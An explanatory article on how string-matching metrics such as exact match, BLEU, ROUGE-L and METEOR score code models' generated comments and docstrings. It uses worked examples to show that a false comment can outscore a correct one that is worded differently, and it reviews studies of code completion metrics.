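# Why string-matching metrics mislead when code models write comments and documentation

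## What is being scored when a code model writes a comment?

A code model is a language model trained on large amounts of source code that can write or complete programs. Programmers leave comments for one another in that code, so the model also learns to write them, such as a description of what a function does or a note on an awkward line. To measure how good these comments are, researchers usually compare them with the ones developers wrote for the same code and count how much of the wording matches. How much that count means depends on what the comment is for, what input the model had, and where the developer's comment came from.

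### Docstrings, inline comments and API documentation

Take a short function in Python:

```python
def last_index(values, target):
    """Return the index of the last occurrence of target, or -1 if it is absent."""
    # Search from the end, so the first hit is the last occurrence.
    for i in range(len(values) - 1, -1, -1):
        if values[i] == target:
            return i
    return -1
```

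The text in triple quotes is a docstring. *PEP 257* (Goodger and van Rossum, 2001), which sets out Python's docstring conventions, defines it as a string that is the first statement of a module, function, class or method. Python keeps this string while the program runs, so an editor can show it to someone who is about to call the function. The line with the hash sign is an inline comment, which explains the statements below it to someone reading the source. Python ignores it.

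An application programming interface (API) is the set of functions that a library offers to other programs. API documentation is the reference manual for people who use the library without reading its code, and much of it comes from the same comments. In Java, for example, the Javadoc tool collects Javadoc comments, the counterpart of docstrings, and turns them into manual pages.

Goodger and van Rossum say a function's docstring should summarise its behaviour and document its arguments, return value, side effects, exceptions and any restrictions on calling it. They also want it phrased as a command ("Return the index"), where many programmers would write "Returns the index". These are conventions, and practice varies. *Completing Function Documentation Comments Using Structural Information* (Ciurumelea, Alexandru and colleagues, 2023) examined some 18,000 open-source projects in Python and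 Java. The study's parser identified a separate description of the return value in 18% of the docstrings of an average Python project and 45% of those of an average Java project. The median docstring had 26 tokens (words and punctuation marks) in Python and 30 in Java, and the longest had thousands. Two competent developers documenting the same function may therefore differ in length, grammar and what they mention, as well as in word choice.

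### Summarising code and completing a comment

In code summarisation, a model receives a function without its docstring and has to write a short natural-language description of it. *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a collection of ten benchmark tasks for code models, includes this task with test functions in six programming languages. Its own baseline model takes in at most 256 tokens and writes at most 128. The input in this task excludes the code that calls the function, so a model often has little information to work from if the developer's comment explains why the function exists.

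Comment completion means filling in or continuing a comment the developer has already started, given the cursor position and the surrounding code. Mastropaolo, Aghajani and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Study on Code Comment Completion*, built such a task from Java methods by cutting each sentence of a comment at up to five random points and having the model supply the rest. They always left at least the first word in place, because without it the task would be generation from scratch. They also hid all later sentences, assuming that people write comments in order.

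Their main model received the unfinished sentence and the relevant code. For a Javadoc comment, that code was the entire method. For an inline comment, it was the code above and below the comment, as far as the nearest blank line, closing brace or other comment. Other designs give the model less context or ask for less text. Ciurumelea and colleagues, for instance, had their models suggest only the next word, and some versions did not receive the method body.

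More recent experiments often use fill-in-the-middle, in which the model receives the text before and after a gap and writes what belongs in it. Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this format in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* to generate comments in five human languages. They kept the first three tokens of the developer's comment because the models otherwise wrote almost nothing but English. They call the task comment generation, but it is closer to completion because the model is given the comment's opening words.

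Whether a model completes a comment or writes one from scratch affects any score that depends on wording, because the words already written limit what can follow. Mastropaolo and colleagues compared their completion results with earlier work on a similar model. That model, writing Javadoc comments from scratch, reproduced the developer's text exactly about 10% of the time. In completion, the figure was between 16% and 55%, depending on how many words the model had to supply. To match exactly, a model writing from scratch has to mention the same aspects of the function as the developer and describe them in the same words.

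### Where the reference comes from

The metric compares the generated comment with a reference, which is the comment the developer wrote. Hardly anyone writes references for this purpose, so researchers collect them from public code repositories. *CodeSearchNet Challenge* (Husain, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes a collection that much later work uses. The team, from GitHub and Microsoft Research, gathered open-source projects that at least one other project used and whose licences allowed redistribution. Software then split the files into functions and extracted the documentation attached to each. The team discarded documentation shorter than three tokens and functions shorter than three lines, along with test functions, constructors and near-duplicates. That left about 2.3 million functions with documentation and some 4 million without.

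They also kept only the first paragraph of each documentation text, because they wanted training data for code search and a first paragraph is closer in length to a search query. Lu and colleagues then reused the collection for code summarisation, with a few more filters. The reference for a function in their benchmark is therefore the opening paragraph of its docstring, and a model that goes on to explain the parameters gets no credit for doing so.

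Other collections use different kinds of text. *A parallel corpus of Python functions and documentation strings* (2017) pairs 150,370 Python functions with docstrings that average 38.5 tokens. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (Gros, Sezhiyan and colleagues, 2020) compares several such collections, including FunCom and CodeNN. FunCom holds about 2.1 million Java methods, each with the first sentence of its comment, cut off after thirteen words. CodeNN pairs code from answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, with the titles of the questions, so it contains no comments.

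Researchers still gather data this way. *Scientific Code Search at Scale* (2026) reports docstrings on 1.04 million of the 2.58 million functions scanned in NASA's public repositories, ranging from 56% in Fortran to 16% in Matlab. In both NASA's code and the GitHub collection, most functions have no reference comment, so the scores cover only the code that somebody documented.

A function normally has one docstring, so the metric normally has one reference. Katzy and colleagues point out that a machine translation metric can compare the output with several reference texts. These can come from different translators, and a system that agrees with any of them gets credit. A repository preserves only the wording the comment's author chose. Mastropaolo and colleagues concede that treating this wording as the right answer "might be wrong", and Husain and colleagues know that some of the comments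 in their data no longer fit the code.

### Why a sentence cannot be run

Evaluations of generated code largely avoid this dependence on one person's wording. For *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's code model Codex, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote 164 short Python problems by hand. Each has a function signature, a docstring, a solution and an average of 7.7 unit tests. The model writes the function body, and the tests call the function with chosen inputs and check the results. Pass@1 is the probability that a single generated sample passes. Chen and colleagues preferred tests to comparison with a reference solution because many different programs do the same thing, and comparing their text does not show that they are equivalent.

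"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" also describes a model trained for the reverse job, writing docstrings from code. Docstrings could not be evaluated automatically the way code could, so the researchers graded them by hand, ten for each problem and 1,640 in all. They accepted a docstring only if it "uniquely and accurately specifies the code body". They judged 20.3% correct, while the corresponding code-writing model had a pass@1 of 32.2%. The most common failures were leaving out an important detail, such as rounding to two decimal places, and describing a problem that the model had made up from the function's name.

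A test can check the code of `last_index` by calling the function with a list and a target and comparing the result with the expected number. It can't check the docstring this way, because the docstring takes no input and returns nothing. If "last" is changed to "first" in the docstring, every test that passed before will still pass, because Python never acts on that sentence. Whether the sentence is true depends on its meaning and on the behaviour of the code, and in 2021 checking one against the other required a person who understood both.

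### Plausibility

Here, a comment is plausible if a competent reader would accept it as a correct and fitting description of the code, whatever its wording. "Loops over a list" is a correct description of `last_index` but not a fitting one, because it doesn't help anyone who wants to call the function. A reader could accept "Find where target appears for the final time in values; -1 means no match", even though it shares only "the", "target" and "-1" with the original docstring. "Return the index of the first occurrence of target, or -1 if it is absent" is false, even though it keeps fourteen of the original's fifteen words.

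Studies with human graders approximate plausibility in different ways. Katzy and colleagues, for example, had people with native-level command of each comment's language label it as correct, partially correct or incorrect. A correct comment had to contain all the information in the developer's comment and could add more, while a small slip such as a wrong variable name made it partially correct. These rules allow different wording, but a true and useful comment would not count as correct if it described a different aspect of the code from the developer's comment.

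Chen and colleagues graded docstrings against the code itself rather than a reference comment, and they set a very high bar by requiring each docstring to specify the code body uniquely. The model one-line docstring in *PEP 257* would probably fail. It says that the function returns the path of a root directory, but not that the function first looks for a stored value. Few programmers would object to that omission, and their expectations are fairly modest. Katzy and colleagues cite earlier research in which 88% of practitioners expected generated comments to be accurate and 88% expected them to be concise.

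Inline comments are hard to judge by either standard because they often record something that is not in the code. One test item in Mastropaolo and colleagues' study breaks off after "compatibility reasons with", just above a line that writes a zero into a buffer. The line doesn't show what the zero has to be compatible with. A model could complete the sentence in several plausible ways, and only someone who knows the project could say which are true.

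### How the scores arrived

The usual scores for comments were all invented for other tasks. The overlap metrics, which count shared words and word sequences, came from translation and summarisation. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed BLEU, a way to score machine translation without waiting months for human judges, which they called an "automated understudy" for those judges. ROUGE did the same for summaries, and METEOR was another translation metric. Early comment generators, as Gros and colleagues recount, filled in hand-written templates. When open-source repositories made millions of code-comment pairs available, researchers began to treat the comment as a translation of the code into English, and they adopted both the models and the metric used for machine translation.

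Lu and colleagues scored code summarisation with a variant of BLEU for short texts, and three years later, in *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (2024), a four-word version of BLEU was still the standard measure. *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Summarizers* (2023) used BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR. Gros and colleagues doubted the analogy with translation from the start, partly because comments are much more formulaic than ordinary English. Phrases like "factory method for" and "delegates to the" recur so often that two comments can share many words while describing unrelated functions.

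Exact match, prefix match and edit similarity are used to score code autocompletion, where a tool proposes text at the cursor and the developer accepts or repairs it. Exact match gives a point only when the text is identical to the reference, and prefix match measures how far the two agree from the first character. Lu and colleagues scored whole-line code completion by exact match and edit similarity, because they thought the number of edits reflects the work left to the developer. They had removed comments from their data, so the scores covered only code.

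Mastropaolo and colleagues applied the same kind of measure to comments. They counted how often a model got the first word right, the first two, and so on up to ten and beyond, and how many word edits it would take to turn its text into the developer's. They presented the number of edits as the effort needed to turn a prediction into "a correct comment", which is accurate only if the developer's comment is the only correct one.

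These are all string-matching metrics. They measure how closely a comment resembles one developer's sentence, but the people who rely on the scores want to know whether the comment is plausible. A correct comment in different words can therefore score lower than a false one that differs from the reference by a single word, such as "last" instead of "first".

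## How do the scores turn two sentences into a number?

Suppose a function goes through a list of user accounts, counts the ones marked active and returns the total. Its developer wrote the docstring "Return the number of active users.", which is the reference. A code model might write any of these candidates for the same function:

- A: "Returns the number of active users."
- B: "Count the users who are currently active."
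- C: "Return the number of inactive users."

A differs from the reference by one letter and means the same thing, though Python's conventions prefer "Return". B describes the same behaviour in other words, and C is false. A competent reader would find A and B plausible and reject C, so a score that measured plausibility would rank C last.

Some scores compare the two sentences character by character and others word by word. The character-based figures below use the sentences exactly as printed. The word-based figures use them in lower case, without the final full stop.

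### Comparing characters

Exact match is the simplest score. It gives 1 to an output identical to the reference and 0 to any other, so all three candidates score 0. A model's overall score is the average over the test items, which is the share of references it reproduced exactly. *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (2026) criticizes exact match because a random string and a prediction with one wrong character can get the same failing mark. Candidate A is one character away from the reference.

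First-line exact match relaxes this for multi-line outputs by comparing only the first line. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) uses it alongside tests and an LLM judge. The benchmark imitates situations that Microsoft observed in more than a billion code completions, and one of its six categories has models translate between code and text such as docstrings. Models generate five completions for each item, and the score is how often the first line is identical to the reference's. The three candidates have only one line each, so they still score 0. For a longer docstring, the score ignores everything after the first line break, so a model can get full credit for the opening sentence and then describe every parameter wrongly. It can also lose the credit by breaking the line one word earlier than the developer did.

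Prefix match gives partial credit. In *Structure-Aware Corpus Construction and User-Perception-Aligned Metrics...*, Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) define the longest common prefix as the number of consecutive characters that agree, starting from the first, and divide it by the length of the reference so that short and long items are comparable. They had code suggestions in mind, which people read and edit from left to right.

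The reference has 34 characters, including spaces and the full stop. Candidate A matches its first six characters, "Return", but then has an "s" where the reference has a space, so its prefix match is 6/34, or 0.18. The remaining 28 characters of the reference also appear in A, but one place later, so they don't add to the score. C matches as far as "Return the number of " and scores 21/34, or 0.62. B starts with a different letter and scores 0. A candidate that reproduced the whole reference and then added a false second sentence would score 1, because the number of matching characters is divided only by the reference's length.

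Edit similarity doesn't depend on where a difference falls. It starts from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The formula in *RepoCoder* (2023), a study of code completion that draws on a whole repository, is:

```
edit similarity = 1 − distance / length of the longer text
```

Turning A into the reference takes one deletion, and A has 35 characters, so its edit similarity is 1 − 1/35 = 0.97. C has 36 characters and needs two deletions, the "in" of "inactive", so it scores 1 − 2/36 = 0.94. B has 41 characters and needs 28 edits, so it scores 1 − 28/41 = 0.32. Part of B's score is coincidental, since one of the shortest ways to edit B into the reference keeps three letters of "number" while turning it into "users".

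*Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* also reports the distance between the reference and whichever opening stretch of the output is closest to it, because a model may write the right text and then keep going. If the output repeated the reference and then added "Deleted users are ignored.", the full distance would be 27 characters and this second distance would be 0.

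The distance is a poor measure of how much work each of the three candidates leaves the developer. Mastropaolo and colleagues count edits in words, which puts A and C one edit from the reference and B six edits away. But a developer could leave A and B alone, and would have to notice that C is wrong and then correct it. When their main model had to supply the next five words of a comment, an average of 3.2 had to be changed to match the reference. Mastropaolo and colleagues conclude that this might be too much work to be worthwhile, though some of the replaced words may already have been acceptable.

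### Comparing words

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Precision (P) is the subsequence's length divided by the number of words in the candidate, and recall (R) is its length divided by the number of words in the reference. The score is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R).

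The reference and A each have six words. They share the five-word series "the number of active users", so precision and recall are both 5/6 and the score is 0.83. C also has six words and shares five of them, "return the number of users", so it scores 0.83 too. B has seven words. Its longest common series with the reference has two words, either "the users" or "the active", because "users" and "active" come in the opposite order in the reference. Its precision is 2/7, its recall is 2/6 and its score is 0.31.

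BLEU-4 looks for shared sequences of adjacent words, called n-grams, of one to four words. For each length it computes a precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Each n-gram in the reference can be used only once, so a candidate can't raise its score by repeating "the". The fractions for the three candidates are:

| Candidate | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words |
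|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| B | 3/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 |
| C | 5/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 |

The score combines the four precisions with a geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, and multiplies the result by a brevity penalty (BP):

```
BLEU-4 = BP × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)
```

For A the product is 1/3 and the BLEU score is 0.76. For C the product is 1/12 and the score is 0.54. C, the false comment, scores lower because of the position of its changed word. In A the first word differs from the reference, so one n-gram of each length fails to match. In C the fifth word differs, so one word and two n-grams of each greater length fail to match. "Reduce the number of active users" is as false as C, but it would score 0.76, the same as A, because only its first word differs from the reference.

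BLEU has a brevity penalty because a very short text can have high precision. The penalty is 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the reference and c the number in the candidate. A developer might well write "The number of active users". All the n-grams in that phrase occur in the reference, so the four precisions are 1. The phrase has five words and the reference has six, so the penalty is e^(−0.2), or 0.82. Leaving out the verb therefore lowers the BLEU-4 score less than adding an "s" to it.

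B scores 0 because it shares no two-word sequence with the reference, and one zero makes the whole product zero. The three words it shares, "the", "users" and "active", make no difference. Comments often score 0 because they are short. A three-word comment contains no four-word sequence, even if it is identical to the reference. CodeSearchNet's test data includes documentation of that length. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, note that BLEU's inventors meant it for totals over a whole test set and that its scores for single sentences "can be meaningless".

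One common remedy, corpus-level BLEU, adds up the matches and the totals for all comments in the test set before dividing. Long comments then weigh more than short ones, and a comment like B lowers the overall score without forcing it to zero. The other common remedy, smoothing, replaces the zeros with small positive values. *On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes six BLEU variants used for code summaries, and the choice among them can change published results considerably. One variant adds 1 to the matches and to the total for each sequence length of two or more words. It raises B from 0 to 0.21, A from 0.76 to 0.80 and C from 0.54 to 0.64. Another adds only enough to avoid an error in the calculation, which leaves B at practically 0.

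Smaller decisions also change the scores. Without smoothing, A rises from 0.76 to 0.81 and C falls from 0.54 to 0.49 if the software counts the final full stop as a seventh word.

METEOR allows for more differences in wording than the others. As Banerjee and Lavie describe it, the program pairs words in the candidate with words in the reference in three rounds. It first pairs identical words, then words with the same stem, such as "computers" and "computer", and finally words listed as synonyms in WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. Each word can be in only one pair. If several pairings are possible, the program chooses the one that keeps the words closest to the same order.

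From the number of pairs it computes precision and recall, and it gives recall most of the weight. It then counts chunks, which are stretches of paired words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. Many chunks mean that the order differs, and the score goes down by up to half:

```
Fmean   = 10PR / (R + 9P)
penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / paired words)^3
score   = Fmean × (1 − penalty)
```

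"Returns" and "return" have the same stem, so all six words in A are paired in a single chunk. Its score is 0.998, the highest possible for a six-word text. B has four pairs, including "count" and "number", which match as synonyms because WordNet groups them as verbs for finding a total. Its precision is 4/7, its recall is 4/6 and its Fmean is 0.66. No two of the paired words are next to each other in the same order in both sentences, so the penalty is at its maximum and halves the score to 0.33.

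C has five pairs in two chunks and scores 0.81. "Inactive" and "active" are neither synonyms nor forms with the same stem, so the program leaves "inactive" unpaired. It treats all unpaired words alike, so "Return the number of enabled users" would also score 0.81, even though it would be a fair description if "active" means that the account is enabled.

### The three candidates side by side

| Candidate | Plausible? | Exact match | Prefix match | Edit similarity | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 (unsmoothed) | METEOR |
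|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Returns the number of active users." | yes | 0 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| B: "Count the users who are currently active." | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.33 |
| C: "Return the number of inactive users." | no | 0 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

Exact match can't rank the candidates because all of them score 0. Prefix match puts C, the false one, first because it differs from the reference later in the sentence than A does. ROUGE-L ties C with A because each has one word that the reference lacks. Edit similarity, BLEU-4 and METEOR put A first, though edit similarity does so by only 0.03.

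B is the harder test because it is the only candidate a developer might have written without seeing the reference. Every metric that gives B and C different scores puts C well ahead. METEOR's stemming handles "Returns", and its synonym matching credits one word of B, but C, which is false, still scores more than twice as high as B, which is true.

The example may be unrepresentative, since code models seldom write the exact opposite of the developer's sentence. The scores do carry information when a wrong comment is also worded very differently from the developer's. A comment about closing a network connection, for example, would score close to 0 by most of these measures. But B also scores close to 0 by some of them, so a low score can mean either a comment about the wrong thing or a good comment in different words.

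### The arithmetic of free wording

A developer who documents a function usually has several words to choose from. If the function deals with users, the sentence can start with "Return", "Get" or "Count", and it can call the users "active", "enabled" or "current". A model that understands the code perfectly still has to guess which words the developer picked.

Suppose a comment involves ten such choices, the model always makes an acceptable one, and each has an independent 80% chance of matching the developer's. The probability that all ten match is 0.8¹⁰, so a model whose comments are all correct would get an exact match about 11% of the time.

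That figure is very sensitive to the rate of agreement. It would be 35% if the rate were 90%, and 3% if the rate were 70%. A model could therefore more than triple its exact match score, from 11% to 35%, by learning the phrasing developers favour, without its comments becoming more accurate.

Prefix match has a related problem, because it ignores everything after the first disagreement. Liu and colleagues write the probability that the match stops after exactly k characters as the probability that the first k are right times the probability that the next is wrong. The same reasoning applies to choices of words. If each of ten choices has an 80% chance of agreeing, the match ends after exactly k choices with probability 0.8^k × 0.2, for any k below ten. One comment in five gets no credit because the first choice differs, and 59% match no further than the third. The average match covers 3.6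 of the ten choices, even though eight agree on average.

Overlap scores fall less. If each choice is a single word and the sentence keeps its structure, ROUGE-L would be about 0.8. BLEU-4 counts a sequence of n words as a match only if all n agree, so its four precisions would be about 0.8, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41. Over a large test set, a model that made no mistakes would have a BLEU-4 score of roughly 0.57.

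In practice, word choices aren't independent, because one choice often forces others. After "Return", the developer needs something like "the number of", but after "Count", simply "the users". B makes one different decision at the start, to use a verb that already contains the idea of a number, and ends up sharing only three words with the reference. A score based on matching words can therefore penalize the model several times for a single free choice.

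The other effect helps the model, because many comments consist of stock phrases in which one word nearly determines the next. Mastropaolo and colleagues found that their main model predicted the next word correctly more than half the time in Javadoc comments and more than a quarter of the time in inline comments. If each word were an independent guess with a 50% chance of being right, the model would get ten in a row about once in a thousand comments. Yet when it had to supply more than ten words, it reproduced all of them in 13% of cases overall. For inline comments, which are less formulaic, the figure was only 1%.

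The successes are therefore likely to be concentrated in boilerplate. In one example from the same study, taken from an Amazon library, the missing words were "contain a list of AWS CloudFormation account limits and their values". The main model got this wrong, although it had received the method's code. The simple comparison model got it right, although it saw none of the code and predicted each word from the four before it. Presumably its training data contained nearly the same sentence. A high exact match score can come from comments like this, which leave little to choose or understand.

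### Why one reference is seldom enough

More references would reduce the problem. In the translation data that Banerjee and Lavie used to test METEOR, each sentence had four reference translations. METEOR compares the candidate with each one separately and keeps the best score, while BLEU counts an n-gram as a match if it occurs in any reference. If four developers had each described a function independently, and a correct model had an 11% chance of exactly matching each description, it would match at least one about 37% of the time.

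Suppose a second developer had documented the example function as "Counts the users that are active," which is closer to candidate B's wording. With this as a second reference, B's METEOR score would rise from 0.33 to 0.73, and its best ROUGE-L score from 0.31 to 0.62. Its unsmoothed BLEU-4 score would still be 0, because B shares no three-word sequence with either reference.

C would still score 0.81 and 0.83 and stay ahead of B. Taking the best score over several references can raise the score of a true comment that was rated too low, but it can't lower the score of a false one. It would take many references in many styles before most true comments scored higher than a sentence that copies a reference and changes one word.

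Code datasets rarely have even two references per function, because a repository normally keeps one docstring for each and adding more takes a lot of work. The Java test set that Shi and colleagues took from CodeSearchNet has 26,897 methods, so giving each one four references would mean writing some 80,000 new comments. Each comment is also harder to write than a reference translation, which requires only the sentence and a command of both languages, because the writer has to work out what an unfamiliar method does and perhaps what the rest of the project uses it for.

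Purpose-built benchmarks can also have only one reference per item. Kumarappan and colleagues used language models to generate their 1,800 items and had people review them, but each item has a single reference completion. A model could easily produce alternative wordings, but somebody would have to check that each one is true of the code.

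## Do exact and prefix match work better for code than for comments?

Exact match and prefix match are fairer to code than to comments, because a half-finished line of code usually leaves the writer fewer choices. Suppose a developer is writing the function that counts active users and has typed this much:

```python
return sum(1 for user in users if user.
```

The missing text is `active)`. If the program calls the field `active`, a model that writes `enabled)` is wrong, even though the two words mean much the same. But in the docstring, a model could complete "Return the number of" with "active users", "users who are active" or "users with active accounts", and a competent reader would accept any of them.

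Code can also be written in several correct ways. The developer could have built a list of the active users and returned its length, or counted them in a loop, and both versions would pass the same tests. The number of acceptable answers grows with the length of the gap, and most of the evidence supporting exact and prefix match comes from gaps of a line or two.

### The evidence from short completions

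Matching is popular partly because it is fast and needs no unit tests. Liu and colleagues call unit tests the gold standard for code but too expensive to produce at scale. Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues (2025), in *Excision Score*, cite an evaluation that took two days for some 300 software-engineering tasks, including the time the model took to write its answers. ByteDance's *Seed-Coder* (2025) report gives exact match scores for all three of its code completion benchmarks and edit similarity for two of them.

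A small manual check from 2021 suggests that exact match seldom rejects correct code. In *An Empirical Study on the Usage of Transformer Models for Code Completion*, Ciniselli, Cooper and colleagues (2021) hid parts of Java methods and trained T5, a language model that turns one text into another, to restore them. The hidden part was the end of a line, a construct such as the condition of an `if` statement, or a block of up to two statements. The best version of T5 exactly reproduced the developer's text for 66% to 69% of the ends of lines and about 29% of the blocks.

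The first author then read 200 of the predictions that had failed to match and found three that would do the same thing as the developer's code. In each, the developer had typed brackets that the code didn't need, such as `(entry)` where T5 wrote `entry`. Several other predictions were wrong but might have saved some typing, such as those that got all but one of a method's arguments right.

Three in 200 is 1.5%, and even allowing for sampling error, the true share is unlikely to be much above 4%. But the sample favours exact match. All 200 predictions came from the group in which T5 was most confident, and about 90% of that group matched the reference. These predictions tend to be short, with the correct ones averaging three tokens, compared with six in the least confident group. A model is also unlikely to be very confident when several answers are equally good, because it divides its probability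 among them. The check therefore largely left out the cases where a correct alternative was most likely.

### Putting systems in order

A score can be unfair to individual answers and still rank systems correctly if it is about equally unfair to every system. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this. It studies tools that search the rest of a project for relevant code and give it to the model together with the unfinished file. These tools first split the project's files into pieces, and the paper compares four ways of doing so. One makes each function a piece, and another keeps only declarations, without the function bodies. The sliding window takes a fixed amount of text at a time, and cAST follows the syntax of the code and merges small neighbouring parts.

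The team ran every method with several search tools, models and settings. On their main benchmark, RepoEval, the results were:

| Method | Exact match, calls to the project's own functions | Exact match, whole lines | Mean prefix match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 46.23% | 56.91% | 0.464 |
| cAST | 45.93% | 56.54% | 0.459 |
| Declarations | 45.85% | 54.84% | 0.431 |
| Functions | 42.27% | 51.27% | 0.379 |

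Exact match and prefix match give the same ranking. The prefix scores cover only completions that failed to match exactly, so they add information to the exact match rates. With the sliding window, even the failed completions matched the reference for longer. Wu and colleagues conclude that exact match "faithfully reflects the underlying quality ordering".

The data don't fully support that conclusion. Both scores compare the output with the same reference, and the team ran no tests, so the study shows only that two string-matching metrics agree. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that exact match gives no credit to correct code that differs from the reference, and they leave tests and LLM judges to future work. The order of the top three methods also changed on a set of Java tasks, where cAST came first and the sliding window third, while cutting by function stayed last.

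The comparison was favourable to exact match because it used the same models under every method and changed only the retrieved code. Any mismatch between a model's style and the benchmark's would lower all four scores by a similar amount. When different models are compared, the effect of a mismatch need not cancel out. On the second benchmark, CrossCodeEval, without any retrieved code, DeepSeek-Coder (2023) matched 10.4% of the references and Qwen3.5 (2026) only 2.4%. On RepoEval, Qwen3.5 did better than DeepSeek-Coder with all four methods. Wu and colleagues worried that the low-scoring models were poorly matched to the style of completion that CrossCodeEval requires, and they left three of them out of that part of the study.

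Studies of comments often compare models, and comments vary more in style than lines of code do. Even a comparison of retrieval methods could mislead, because if one method shows the model more of the project's existing comments, the model can pick up their phrasing and match more references without describing the code any better.

### Which suggestions programmers accept

Liu and colleagues checked the scores against the behaviour of programmers at ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company with its own coding assistant. They logged the assistant's suggestions from 3 March to 24 April 2025 and kept 10,769 after removing duplicates and inconsistent records. A suggestion counted as adopted if the user pressed Tab, even if they then edited it. The reference was the text the user finally confirmed by pressing Enter.

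Liu and colleagues compared each day's adoption rate with that day's scores, using only days with at least 100 completions. They measured the correlation with Pearson's r, which is 1 when two quantities rise and fall together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The correlation with adoption was 0.75 for the length of the common prefix and 0.65 for exact match. Dividing the prefix length by the reference length lowered the correlation to 0.69. The researchers' explanation is that people edit from left to right, so a suggestion that starts correctly is worth accepting even if the end needs repair.

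The explanation is plausible, but the data support it only weakly. The period had 53 days, so each correlation uses at most 53 points. With 53 points, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.60 to 0.85, which includes the figure for exact match. Daily averages also don't show which suggestions people accepted. On a day when many programmers write routine code, the model's suggestions will match more often and people will press Tab more often, even if nobody chooses a suggestion for its opening characters.

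The two scores can also disagree. When the team changed how it cut up the training data, exact match on C++ rose from 16.5% to 16.7%, while the average common prefix fell from 5.2 to 4.8 characters. The differences are small, but a developer choosing between the two models would pick a different one depending on which score they used.

A more serious problem is that accepting a suggestion changes the reference. Suppose a programmer is about to write the docstring "Return the number of active users." when the assistant suggests "Count the users who are currently active." The programmer finds the suggestion good enough and accepts it unchanged. The suggestion is now its own reference in the log, so its exact match is 1. If the programmer had ignored it and typed the original sentence, the same suggestion would have scored 0. Some of the correlation between matching and adoption therefore exists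 because accepting a suggestion makes it match.

Developers wrote the references in comment benchmarks without seeing the model's output, so a correlation from ZTE's logs is weak evidence of how well a match with a repository comment predicts acceptance. The logs also come from an assistant that Liu and colleagues built for code, and they include no separate result for comments.

Accepting a suggestion does not prove that it is correct. In *To Tab or Not to Tab* (2026), researchers counted how many accepted suggestions programmers then modified and how many they deleted. They also recorded how often people accepted an incorrect suggestion, which counted as failing an attention check. Acceptance still has some value as a measure. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026) cites earlier work in which the acceptance rate correlated strongly with how productive programmers felt. But a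 programmer who accepts a false comment gets no error message, so the mistake can stay in the project and others may later rely on it.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a more cautious use of matching at Microsoft. Each item in one benchmark has one or more suggestions that people have rated as bad, acceptable or good. If the model's output matches one of these, it gets the same rating. Otherwise, an LLM judge rates it, using the labelled suggestions as examples. A failed match therefore doesn't count as a mistake, and a match with a suggestion rated as bad scores 0. Microsoft's engineers still found that such benchmarks predict the results of live experiments imperfectly, and they also test new models on users.

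### Near misses in code and in comments

Prefix match and edit similarity give partial credit, on the theory that a nearly correct answer saves work. Dibia, Fourney and colleagues tested this theory for code in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (2023). They recruited 49 professional programmers and analysed the answers of 46. The participants saw short Python problems from the benchmark that Chen and colleagues wrote for Codex, each with the reference solution and a solution from one of five models. They rated how accurate the model's code was, how useful it would be as a starting point, and how much effort it would take to correct.

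Perceived usefulness correlated more strongly with whether the code passed its tests (0.62) than with edit similarity (0.48) or BLEU (0.36). The study didn't cover exact match or prefix match. It deliberately included many problems on which tests and edit similarity disagreed, so the gap might be smaller in an ordinary sample.

Similarity to the reference still helped predict how useful programmers found code that failed its tests. Of the 213 failing solutions, the programmers rated 90, or 42%, as at least somewhat useful. Failing solutions that looked unlike the reference usually got low ratings, while those that looked like it got ratings across the whole scale. When Dibia and colleagues gave full marks to code that passed and scored code that failed by its edit similarity to the reference, the correlation between score and usefulness rose to 0.70.

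One of their examples is a function that counts the even and odd digits of a number. The model's version had an edit similarity of 0.93 but failed the tests because it couldn't handle negative numbers. Programmers still valued it, since adding a call that removes the minus sign fixes it. The false docstring "Return the number of inactive users." has almost the same edit similarity to its reference, 0.94, and is just as easy to repair. But the developer has to notice the error first, and there are no failed tests to reveal the extra "in". An almost correct comment can therefore be worse than a completely wrong one, which a reader would recognise as wrong.

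Edit similarity was useful in this study because Dibia and colleagues used it alongside test results, to distinguish among solutions that had already failed a test. Comments also lack such test results, so a comment with high edit similarity can be correct or can contain a single word that makes it wrong.

### The 2021 study of comment completion

The study by Mastropaolo and colleagues is a good comparison for the work on code because the two teams shared members and used the same kind of model and the same collection of Java methods. They tested T5 and a 5-gram model, which guesses each word from the four before it, on 209,222 unfinished comments. In the code study, the models could predict a single missing token correctly more than 95% of the time, although that token was often just a semicolon or a bracket. The comparable rates for comments were just over half in Javadoc comments and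 a quarter in inline ones.

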